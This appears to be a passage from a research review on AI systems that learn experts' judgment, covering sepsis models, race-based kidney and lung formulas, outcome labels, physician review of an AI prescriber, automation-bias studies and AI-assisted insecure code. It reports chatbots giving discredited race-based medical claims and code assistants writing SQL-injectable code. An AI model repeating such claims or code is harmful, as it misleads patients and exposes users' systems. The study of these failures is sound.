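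Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well models could predict from doctors' actions alone. They used billing records from 42.9 million stays at 973 US hospitals. The records listed the tests and drugs each patient received on the first day and basic details such as age, but no test results, vital signs or notes. They compared their models' AUCs with the best published AUCs for models that used full medical records.

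| Outcome | First-day bills | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The billing models came close to the full-record models, even though a patient admitted at 11:30 p.m. had only half an hour of "first day" data. The two columns come from different hospitals and patients, so the gaps are only approximate. The result shows that doctors' actions would have been enough for most of the full-record models' accuracy, but not that those models relied on them. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues therefore suggest that a model should beat the billing figures before anyone claims it can guide a doctor's decisions.

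A model of this kind can also mislead the doctor whose actions it uses. A doctor may order a test for a dangerous condition and rule the condition out when the result is normal. The model may still give the patient a high score because the test was ordered. The doctor might then look for a danger when the high score reflects only their own earlier suspicion.

### A sepsis warning that came after the doctors' suspicion

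Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of the records software in hundreds of US hospitals, was built to warn doctors before sepsis develops. Its first version used antibiotics as an input. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested that version in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The model updated each patient's risk score every 20 minutes, so the researchers could check its accuracy at different points.

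| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before doctors ordered related tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors had acted, about 5% of the patients the sepsis model flagged had sepsis, no better than flagging patients at random. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, doctors ordered a related test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the team suspected some of the model's data encoded clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

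Accuracy fell partly because less is known about a patient early in the stay. To separate this effect from the Epic model's reliance on doctors' orders, Kamran and colleagues built a basic model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third rows of the table, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The Epic model therefore lost 0.06 more than the basic model, and perhaps that difference came from its reliance on orders. This estimate is rough because the two models also differed in other ways.

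An Epic spokesperson disputed the implication that the tool is unhelpful, pointing to hospitals that had used the same model with different workflows and published improvements in patients' outcomes (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*, Becker's Hospital Review). A warning that only repeats one doctor's suspicion could still help if it reaches a nurse or another doctor who doesn't yet share that suspicion.

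### Why such a tool fails when nobody suspects the illness

The brake light in the driving example came on only after someone had braked, and a doctor's order is a similar shortcut. Some made-up numbers show what the model learns from it. Out of 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis. Experienced doctors order a blood culture for 40 of these 50, and for 95 of the 950 who don't have it. A model that sees only the orders learns the following:

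| | Patients | With sepsis | Risk the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor ordered a culture | 135 | 40 | about 30% |
| No culture ordered | 865 | 10 | about 1% |

These risks are correct for the hospital where the experienced doctors work. But the model gives a high score only to patients whose doctors are already concerned. The 10 patients whose sepsis the doctors missed get a score of 1%, lower than the 5% they would get without any patient information. The missing order counts as evidence that they are fine, even though these are the cases where a warning would be most useful.

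The problem is worse for a novice. Suppose a newly qualified doctor working alone recognizes sepsis less often and orders cultures for only 10 of the 50 patients who have it. The model gives the other 40 a reassuring score only because the doctor didn't order a test. Its accuracy at the first hospital depended on expertise that the novice doesn't have, and the novice can't tell this from the score.

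### The second version, and judgment that returns through the label

Epic released a much better version of its model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and only slightly lower, 0.80 to 0.90, for predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics or related tests. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

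*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medications and procedures among the new version's inputs, so the model still uses some of the doctors' actions. But the small fall in AUC is good evidence that it no longer depends on doctors having recognized the illness. However, Wong and colleagues excluded some early cases from the test, between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases at each site, because the model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count.

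Clinicians' judgment also affects how the illness is defined. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient's organs had deteriorated around the same time. A patient whose sepsis no doctor suspected therefore counts as not having had it, and if Epic's model flags that patient, the alert counts as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis includes no untreated cases. Epic trained the model on the same definition, so training also rewarded it for giving these patients low scores.

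The label can also be late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the definition that many models learn to predict. On those cases, a model that predicted the label three hours ahead would have been about four hours behind the clinicians. Doctors may be slower in practice, though, because sepsis is harder to notice on a busy ward than in a written case read with sepsis in mind.

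### Discredited formulas in chatbots' answers

Language models learn medicine from what clinicians have written, including advice that the profession has since abandoned. The best-studied example is the adjustment for race in estimates of kidney function. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A formula from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, so an estimate of 18 became about 21. In the United States, a patient can usually start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once the estimate is 20 or less, so the adjustment could delay a transplant. In 2021, a national task force recommended a formula without race.

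In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Claude nine questions, five times each. Two physicians checked every answer for discredited claims about race and found some from all four chatbots. When asked how to calculate kidney function, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended using race and justified it with false statements about Black people's muscle mass. All four chatbots also described differences in skin thickness between Black and white people that don't exist.

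These are shared errors. Omiye and colleagues took some of their questions from a 2016 study in which medical students and residents held the same false beliefs about skin and pain. The chatbots did better on notorious myths, and all correctly denied that white people have larger brains. Omiye and colleagues suggest that feedback from human raters may have corrected some sensitive answers. That would help explain the pattern, because raters can correct only the myths they recognize.

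Some errors appeared in only a few of the five attempts, so a single test could easily have missed them. For lung capacity, the chatbots gave race-based answers only when the question mentioned a Black patient. A novice who asked the general question would have got an acceptable answer, and might then have trusted the chatbot's answer about a Black patient.

The lung formulas also show that an error may have been official advice until recently. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the main American and European lung societies did not endorse equations without race until 2023, the year of Omiye and colleagues' test. Nearly all the chatbots' training text on the subject predated that change, and a model that copies earlier experts perfectly can still be wrong by current standards.

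It is also not certain that the new standard is right. The new lung equations average the values for different racial groups. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* calculates that, in one set of US survey data, this amounts to assuming that social conditions cause 62% of the gap in lung function between Black and white people. Some groups have also warned that removing race from medical formulas could widen disparities. An evaluator who marks the old lung formula as wrong is again relying on current expert opinion.

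Later tests of newer models have mostly measured different things. Two reasoning models from 2025, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, misrepresented the racial makeup of patients for 78% and 89% of the conditions tested, compared with 67% for GPT-4. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* compared how accurately models diagnosed patients of different races from text. GPT-5 showed no significant differences, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed small ones. Four of the 108 comparisons showed significant differences, and chance alone would produce about five.

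Neither test shows whether a current model would still use the old kidney formula. A model might name the right formula when asked about it but still apply the old adjustment for race when estimating a patient's kidney function. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) describes a way to check this. The researchers give language models the age, sex, creatinine level and race of 20,000 simulated patients and ask for an estimate of each patient's kidney function. If race changes the estimates when the other three are the same, the models are still using the adjustment.

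### Learning from what happened to the patient

Developers can avoid copying a doctor's judgment by training a model on an *outcome label*, which is based on what later happened instead of what an expert decided. A model trained this way can find things the experts overlooked.

*An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson et al., 2021) examined why Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than white patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the grading system, which dates from the 1950s, might overlook some kinds of damage. Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network on X-rays from a study of 4,172 people to predict the patients' own pain scores. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain,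 and the network's predictions accounted for 43%.

A model trained on the radiologists' grades would have learned to overlook whatever the grades leave out, and the error would have stayed hidden. The pain scores revealed it because they came from the patients and so don't contain the radiologists' mistakes. They measure damage imperfectly, though, since people with similar knees can report very different pain.

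In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer used patients' outcomes to look for doctors' mistakes. They trained a model to predict which emergency patients, if tested for a blocked heart artery, would then be treated for one. Doctors tested many patients whose predicted risk was too low for the test to be of much use. They also left many high-risk patients untested, some of whom later had heart attacks or died. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found signs that the doctors paid too much attention to obvious symptoms, such as chest pain, and too little to other evidence.

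A model trained to predict these doctors' *testing decisions* would have learned the same wrong weights. A novice following it would have tested too many patients who didn't need it and missed some who did.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

The main difficulty with outcome labels is that they are often missing for the patients the experts misjudged. If doctors don't test a patient for a blocked artery, the records don't show whether the patient had one.

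Take 100 patients whose records look identical. Doctors test the 20 who seem most unwell at the bedside, and 6 of them have a blockage. Another 4 blockages go undiscovered among the 80 patients they send home. (These numbers are invented.)

- If developers train the model only on the tested patients, it learns a risk of 6 in 20, or 30%. The true risk for all 100 is 10%, and for the untested patients it is 5%.
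- If they count untested patients as healthy, the model learns a risk of 6%, and its training data include 4 sick patients labeled as well.

Write $T = 1$ if the doctors tested a patient and $Y = 1$ if the patient has a blockage. For patients with the same record $x$,

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid x) = P(T{=}1 \mid x)\,P(Y{=}1 \mid x, T{=}1) + P(T{=}0 \mid x)\,P(Y{=}1 \mid x, T{=}0).$$

We can calculate everything on the right from the data except the last factor, the risk among the untested. That risk could be anything from 0 to 1, so in the example, based on the test results alone, the true risk could be anywhere from 6% to 86%. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't narrow the range.

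Mullainathan and Obermeyer dealt with this in two ways. They checked whether untested patients later had heart attacks or died, which hospitals can find out without having done the test. They also compared patients across emergency shifts with different testing rates. Patients don't choose their shift, so those on different shifts should be similar, and a difference in how they fare can be attributed to the testing. This comparison also indicated that high-risk patients were going without tests they needed.

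Some outcomes partly reflect doctors' decisions. A stent is evidence that a patient had a blockage, but also that a doctor thought it needed treatment. Death is more objective, but it still depends on the care the patient received. If doctors treat a group of high-risk patients so well that they rarely die, a model trained on deaths learns that these patients are at low risk. A novice who relies on the model might then withhold the treatment that was keeping them alive.

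Developers may also choose a *proxy*, an easily measured outcome that stands in for the one they care about. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future medical costs as a proxy for illness. The US health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The costs reflected many earlier decisions about who got care, even though no doctor had labeled these patients.

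### What a doctor's approval can catch

Many hospitals and regulators check a clinical AI system by asking doctors whether they agree with it. A pilot in Utah relies on this kind of check. It lets a system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments ("Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions", Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a sample each week.

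Such a review has the same limits however the system was trained. A physician can catch a prescription that most physicians would recognize as wrong, such as an acne cream for a rash that is clearly not acne. These are mostly errors the system introduced, and advance approval keeps them from reaching the patient. The short list also limits the harm an undetected mistake can do.

The chance of catching an error depends on how common it is and on whether the reviewer can recognize it. If the error affects a share $h$ of patients and the reviewer spots it with probability $d$ when it occurs, the chance of catching it at least once in $n$ reviews is

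$$1 - (1 - hd)^n.$$

With a reviewer who never misses the error ($d = 1$), the chances are as follows:

| The error affects | Caught in the first 100 patients | Caught in the first 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 patient in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 patient in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |

The review is therefore likely to reveal common errors but could easily miss a rare one. If the reviewer shares the error, $d$ is zero and so is the chance of catching it, however many patients the review covers. For example, guidelines advise against prescribing an antibiotic cream on its own for acne because it encourages resistant bacteria. A physician who habitually prescribes it alone would approve the same prescription from an AI system.

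A reviewer may also be missing the same information as the system. If a patient is pregnant and the questionnaire doesn't ask, neither the system nor the physician has a reason to avoid a drug that is unsuitable in pregnancy. A physician who sees the system's choice before forming an opinion may also be swayed by it, which lowers $d$ even for errors the physician would normally notice.

Following up with the patients would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewer's opinion. If many patients' skin hasn't improved after three months, or some have had bad reactions, the prescriptions may have been wrong even though a physician approved every one. Someone would have to contact all the patients, because those who come back on their own are not a typical sample.

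## How novices respond to wrong advice they cannot check

A physician reviewing an assistant's prescriptions can recognize many of the bad ones, but a novice often can't and so may have good reason to accept whatever the assistant suggests.

### Why it can make sense to follow everything

In the 1,000-case example, the novice gets 70% of cases right alone and the assistant gets 92% right. If the novice can't tell which of the assistant's answers are wrong, the best policy is to follow them all. This raises the novice's accuracy to 92%, but the novice also repeats all the assistant's errors in the other 8% of cases.

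Disagreeing with the assistant isn't a good enough reason for a novice to overrule it. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, the assistant is right 92% of the time, the novice is right 70% of the time, and they make their errors independently. The assistant is right and the novice wrong in 0.92 × 0.30 = 27.6% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.08 × 0.70 = 5.6%. So when they disagree, the assistant is right 83% of the time.

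The novice could instead reject only the answers that look suspicious and decide those cases alone. Write $a$ for the assistant's accuracy, $q$ for the user's own accuracy (the same on every kind of case), $r$ for the share of right answers that the user rejects and $d$ for the share of wrong ones. The user's accuracy with the assistant is then

$$a - a(1-q)\,r + (1-a)\,q\,d.$$

The second term is the loss from rejecting right answers, and the third is the gain from rejecting wrong ones. Being selective pays only if

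$$\frac{d}{r} > \frac{a(1-q)}{(1-a)\,q}.$$

With an assistant that is right 92% of the time, the requirement depends heavily on how good the user is:

| User's accuracy alone | How many times more often the user must reject a wrong answer than a right one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11.5 |
| 70% | 4.9 |
| 80% | 2.9 |
| 90% | 1.3 |

Acting on a mild suspicion that the assistant is wrong can raise an expert's accuracy but lower a novice's. Suppose the assistant is right 92% of the time, and two users each reject 20% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, using their own answers instead. A novice who is right 70% of the time alone would drop from the 92% they would get by accepting every answer to 90.4%, while an expert who is right 90% of the time alone would rise to 92.5%.

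Novices can also look answers up, but this takes time. If the assistant is 92% accurate, a novice has to check 12.5 answers on average to find one error. At half an hour per check, finding an error takes more than six hours, and it would take 50 hours if the assistant were 99% accurate. Novices therefore have less reason to check any one answer as the assistant improves, although the remaining errors are just as harmful.

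The novice doesn't need to know the assistant's exact accuracy, since anything above 70% leads to the same policy of following its advice. If the developers tested the assistant against the experts' own answers, the published accuracy might be close to 100%. The novice would then follow the assistant for a good reason, without knowing that 8% of the answers were wrong.

### Right and wrong advice about skin lesions

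Several experiments have tested whether people follow good and bad advice. In one of the largest, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (*Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition*, 2020) asked 302 people from 41 countries to diagnose images of skin lesions. Most were dermatologists or dermatology trainees, and some were general practitioners. They chose among seven diagnoses, first alone and then with help from a neural network.

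When participants saw the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Seeing only the probability of malignancy did not help them choose among the diagnoses. The least experienced participants gained the most, although experience and gain were only weakly correlated (–.18). The least experienced changed their first diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 15% for the most experienced.

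Advice raised experts' diagnostic accuracy by about 13 percentage points when they were unsure, but changed it by less than one point when they were confident. Confident experts were usually right, so they had little to gain from advice and good reason to keep their own answers. The least experienced participants tended to accept advice that contradicted their answers even when they felt confident.

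Tschandl and colleagues then gave 155 of the participants faulty advice. When the network favored the right diagnosis, they switched the probabilities so that it favored a random wrong one. These participants had gained a median of 9.5 percentage points with good advice, and they lost a median of 6.3 with the faulty advice. Participants in every experience group were susceptible to the faulty advice.

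Participants gave a first answer before they saw the advice, so this comparison shows that the advice did harm by leading people to give up right answers for wrong ones. The size of the loss is harder to generalize, because a random wrong diagnosis is sometimes obviously absurd, and a more plausible one might have persuaded more people.

### Whether experience protects

The clearest evidence that experience helps comes from a study of radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

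| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got most of the mammograms wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

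The radiologists had some reason to trust the system, because its first ten suggestions were all correct. If it had been correct only 70% of the time, as it was in the later set, the chance of that would have been less than 3%.

Anyone who accepted every suggestion on the last 40 mammograms would have been right on 28 of them, or 70%. The rates in the table imply that the inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62%, the moderately experienced on about 64% and the very experienced on about 71%. The first two groups would have done better by accepting every suggestion, even though 12 of the 40 were wrong, because they lost more by rejecting right suggestions than they gained by rejecting wrong ones.

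The drop in accuracy can't all be attributed to automation bias. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, so some might have misread the same mammograms anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated and so treats the figures as a response to supposed AI advice, not to a real tool.

In another mammography study, the median radiologist's sensitivity, or share of cancers found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear (AuntMinnie, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*). Eye tracking showed that the radiologists looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A false all-clear may therefore keep people from seeing the evidence that would have made them doubt it.

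In a small study of brain scans, only very experienced readers were unaffected by an AI's false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared nine readers' ratings of 20 scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were wrong, such as one that marked a harmless widening where a small artery branches off, which looks much like an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings with such false alarms as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Unlike the mammography experiment, this study included a comparison without AI, though each group's figures come from only a few people.

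*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), a study of chest X-ray diagnosis, had a more mixed result. It included 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients with the help of written advice, which was accurate for six and inaccurate for two. Human experts prepared all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI.

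| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both cases with inaccurate advice | 28% | 42% |
| Right on both cases with inaccurate advice | 28% | 17% |
| Right on half of all eight cases or fewer | 3% | 28% |

The radiologists were better than the other physicians at resisting wrong advice, but more than a quarter of them never resisted it. Nothing else that Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted who would be susceptible within either group. Both groups did better with accurate advice than with wrong advice, and by similar margins (40% for the radiologists and 38% for the other physicians).

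These results are compatible because there are two ways to measure vulnerability. One is how often people follow wrong advice, and novices usually follow it more often. The other is how much accuracy they lose by following it, which also depends on how accurate they would have been without it. As in the 1,000-case example, the loss on the affected cases is $fq$, where $f$ is the rate at which someone follows the advice and $q$ is the accuracy they would have had on those cases without it.

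Suppose an expert would be right 90% of the time alone and follows wrong advice in half of cases, while a novice would be right 40% of the time alone and follows it in 80%. When the advice is wrong, the expert's accuracy falls by 45 percentage points to 45%, and the novice's falls by 32 points to 8%. The expert is still much more accurate than the novice, but loses more because the expert's accuracy was higher to begin with. So the claim that novices are more vulnerable is well supported if it means that they follow wrong advice more often, but less so if it means that wrong advice always reduces their accuracy more.

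### Systematic errors and explanations

Models that copy experts tend to make the same error on the same kind of case. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how clinicians respond to such systematic errors. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged, for each patient, how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

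The clinicians first assessed two patients alone. They then saw a standard model's predictions for three patients and a deliberately biased model's predictions for three others. One biased model, for example, predicted a high probability of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap explaining which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

| | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
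|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | –11.3 points | –9.1 points |

The changes in the table are relative to the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0%. The biased model lowered accuracy roughly four times as much as the standard model raised it, but a trial that measured only average accuracy could easily miss this. If the bias affected 8% of patients and the effects were the same as in the table, the model without explanations would still raise overall accuracy by about 1.8 points. Overall accuracy would fall only if the bias affected more than about 20% of patients.

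The best estimate is that explanations reduced the harm by 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 7.2 points to an increase of 2.7, so Jabbour and colleagues could not establish that explanations helped at all. They also could not rule out a useful effect, since a reduction of 7.2 points would remove well over half of the harm.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for the age-biased model highlighted features such as low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. To detect the bias from these heatmaps, a clinician had to know what they represented, notice that they highlighted the bones, and work out that the model was responding to the patient's age. A complete beginner might not even know that bone density was irrelevant.

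Explanations may add little even when the advice is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

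### Programmers and insecure code

Writing secure software is a good test of how people use advice they can't fully check, because insecure code usually still runs. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related tasks. Of these people, 33 could use an assistant based on Codex, an early code model, and 14 could not. Both groups could search the internet.

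| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a name to a database | 36% | 50% |

There was no clear difference on the fifth task, which was in C. The groups were small, so 3% is one person and 21% of those without the assistant is three. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and adjusted for the participants' backgrounds, the p-value was 0.056. That is not significant by convention, but the evidence is hardly weaker than at 0.049.

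In the database task, Codex often wrote code that pasted whatever the user typed straight into a database command, instead of safely treating it as a name. Someone could then type a command instead of a name and the database would run it, which is called an SQL injection. The code worked when participants tested it with ordinary names, and 36% of those with the assistant submitted an answer with this flaw, compared with 7% of those without.

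On all five tasks, people with the assistant were on average more confident that their answers were secure than people without it. Among those who had the assistant, people who gave insecure answers trusted it more than people who gave secure ones. Trust may have led people to accept bad code, or people who knew enough to spot bad code may have lost their trust. On most tasks, people with security experience copied the assistant's code into their answers less often. On the database task, for example, they copied 7% of its outputs, while people without that experience copied 25%.

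Codex is long out of date, and later results are more favorable to AI. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, asked 159 developers, mostly freelancers, to build part of a web application and told all of them to pay attention to security. The average security score, out of 5, was 1.81 for the group that used no AI, 2.07 for the group that used the free version of Google's Gemini and 2.26 for the group that used the paid version. The differences all favored AI but were not statistically significant.

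The table shows the results for individual flaws, which are more revealing. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker plant code in a page that other people see, and cross-site request forgery lets another website trick a user's browser into sending a request.

| Flaw in the finished code | Without AI | With Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 19% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 11% |
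| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 76% |
| Failure to check users' input | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 95% |

Gemini helped developers avoid the two flaws that most of them already avoided, but made almost no difference to the three that most of them failed to avoid. One would expect this if Gemini had learned both good and bad practices from human programmers, but it could have other causes, such as what the developers asked for. A developer building a login page has to store passwords somehow and will probably ask about it, but may not think to ask for an extra such as protection against request forgery.

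In Jost and colleagues' study, people without security experience seemed to gain the most from Gemini. Their average score was 1.80 without AI and 2.68 with the paid version, while people with experience scored 1.81 and 2.00. Each subgroup had only 17 to 31 people, so the pattern is tentative, but it fits the argument that people who can't evaluate good advice should follow it. One participant trusted Gemini's code because they didn't know enough about security to judge it. General programming experience still helped, with about five more years of it raising the odds of passing each security check by 23% after adjusting for other factors.

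The wider evidence is also mixed. Jost and colleagues describe a study of 58 students in which those with an AI assistant introduced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without. They also describe a study of 25 people in which an assistant seemed to help with the harder of two tasks.

In *Helpful or Harmful?*, a pilot by Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), eight PhD students repaired security flaws with and without a language model. The researchers looked for "fake fixes", which pass all the tests the programmer can see but leave the flaw in place. The students produced two in 16 attempts without the model and none in 16 attempts with it. These are far too few attempts to settle the question, but the two fake fixes show that people working alone also write code that only appears to work.

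Programmers can find even deliberately bad advice persuasive. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave freelance developers a ChatGPT-like assistant that recommended storing passwords with MD5, an outdated and insecure method. Of those who received a warning about the insecure suggestion, 32% still accepted it, often with confidence.

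### How accurate users believe the assistant to be

Whether it is reasonable to follow an assistant's advice depends on how accurate the assistant is, and users can misjudge that in two ways. Their confidence can be too high or too low on average, which is poor *calibration*. It can also be no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which is poor *discrimination*. An assistant that reports 92% confidence in every answer and is right 92% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users find the 8% of answers that are wrong.

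*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in the answers of three language models with the models' own confidence. In general, people's confidence matched the models' accuracy less closely than the models' own confidence did, and people were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers chose explanations whose wording reflected how confident the model was. The models therefore had information about their own reliability that their usual explanations did not convey.

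Even with all of that information, users could not reliably pick out the wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed how well models' confidence separates their right answers to factual questions from their wrong ones. The AUC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. In one of its examples, a model would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%.

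A signal of this quality gives a novice who is right 70% of the time little reason to overrule the assistant. Deciding the lowest-confidence cases without the assistant would raise the novice's accuracy from 92% to between about 92.1% and 93.1%. This estimate assumes that the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the novice chooses the best possible cutoff. The signal would be more useful for choosing which answers to look up or take to someone who knows the subject.

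A model's confidence is an especially poor guide to errors that experts share. If every doctor in the training data misread a certain shadow as a fracture, a model trained on their readings would make the same mistake with very high confidence. Showing the user that confidence would make the mistake more convincing.

### Knowing the subject, knowing the tool and having time to check

"Experience" covers several different things, which may be why it protects people in some studies and not in others.

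The first is knowledge of the particular point on which the advice is wrong. The very experienced readers of brain scans presumably knew what a harmless widening of an artery looks like. In the study by Perry and colleagues, the people who correctly restricted access to one folder either already knew that a file path can contain a disguised route out of the folder or learned this online. General seniority is a poor substitute for such knowledge. Gaube and colleagues found large gaps between good and bad advice on two X-rays where the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places where doctors are known to miss things.

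Knowing the subject also helps people ask better questions. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, had 80 freelance developers write code that stores passwords. Many used AI without being told to, and their code was often less secure unless the instructions mentioned security. Developers told both to use AI and to store the passwords securely scored higher than those who didn't use AI. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional software engineers, similarly found that assistants leave out security measures unless someone asks for them. A novice who has never heard of a risk won't ask about it, so they may get worse advice than an expert would get from the same assistant.

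A senior doctor may not know when an AI system tends to fail, since that knowledge is separate from medical expertise. The clinicians who looked at heatmaps of the age-biased model knew plenty about pneumonia, but they also needed to know that models can learn shortcuts. A general distrust of AI doesn't seem to be enough. The radiologists in the chest X-ray study rated advice as worse when they thought an AI had written it, but the supposed source didn't significantly affect their diagnoses.

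Finally, someone may have the knowledge to find an error and still not look for it. Perry and colleagues noticed that Codex often used software libraries whose documentation warned that they were insecure. Anyone could have read those warnings, but several participants ran the code, saw that it worked and moved on. Running the code takes almost no effort, and it can easily feel like a complete check to a beginner.

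### Planted errors and errors learned from experts

In most of these experiments, the researchers planted the wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues made up the suggestions, Tschandl and colleagues substituted random diagnoses, and Jabbour and colleagues trained models to be biased. Planting errors lets researchers know exactly which advice is wrong, but it also means that experts usually knew enough to reject it. They wouldn't have that advantage against a mistake a model had learned from experts like them.

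An expert who repeats an error from the assistant that all experts share does not incur the loss of $fq$, because the expert would have been wrong anyway. But the novice in the 1,000-case example went from 70% right on those cases to 7%. Experience reduced the harm in several of the studies, but when all experts share the error, the least experienced people could be the only ones the assistant makes less accurate.

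A shared error may also come with a more convincing explanation. A heatmap that highlights the bones in a case of suspected pneumonia looks odd to a doctor who knows how to read it. But the chatbots that used the discredited kidney formula justified it with the same false claim about muscle mass that doctors had been taught. A novice who looked up that claim in an older textbook would have found it confirmed.

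The programming studies come closest to testing inherited errors, because Codex and Gemini made their own mistakes after learning from human-written code. Perry and colleagues suggest that the training data may have influenced which libraries Codex chose. However, neither they nor Jost and colleagues traced the flaws to particular code, so the models may have introduced some of them.

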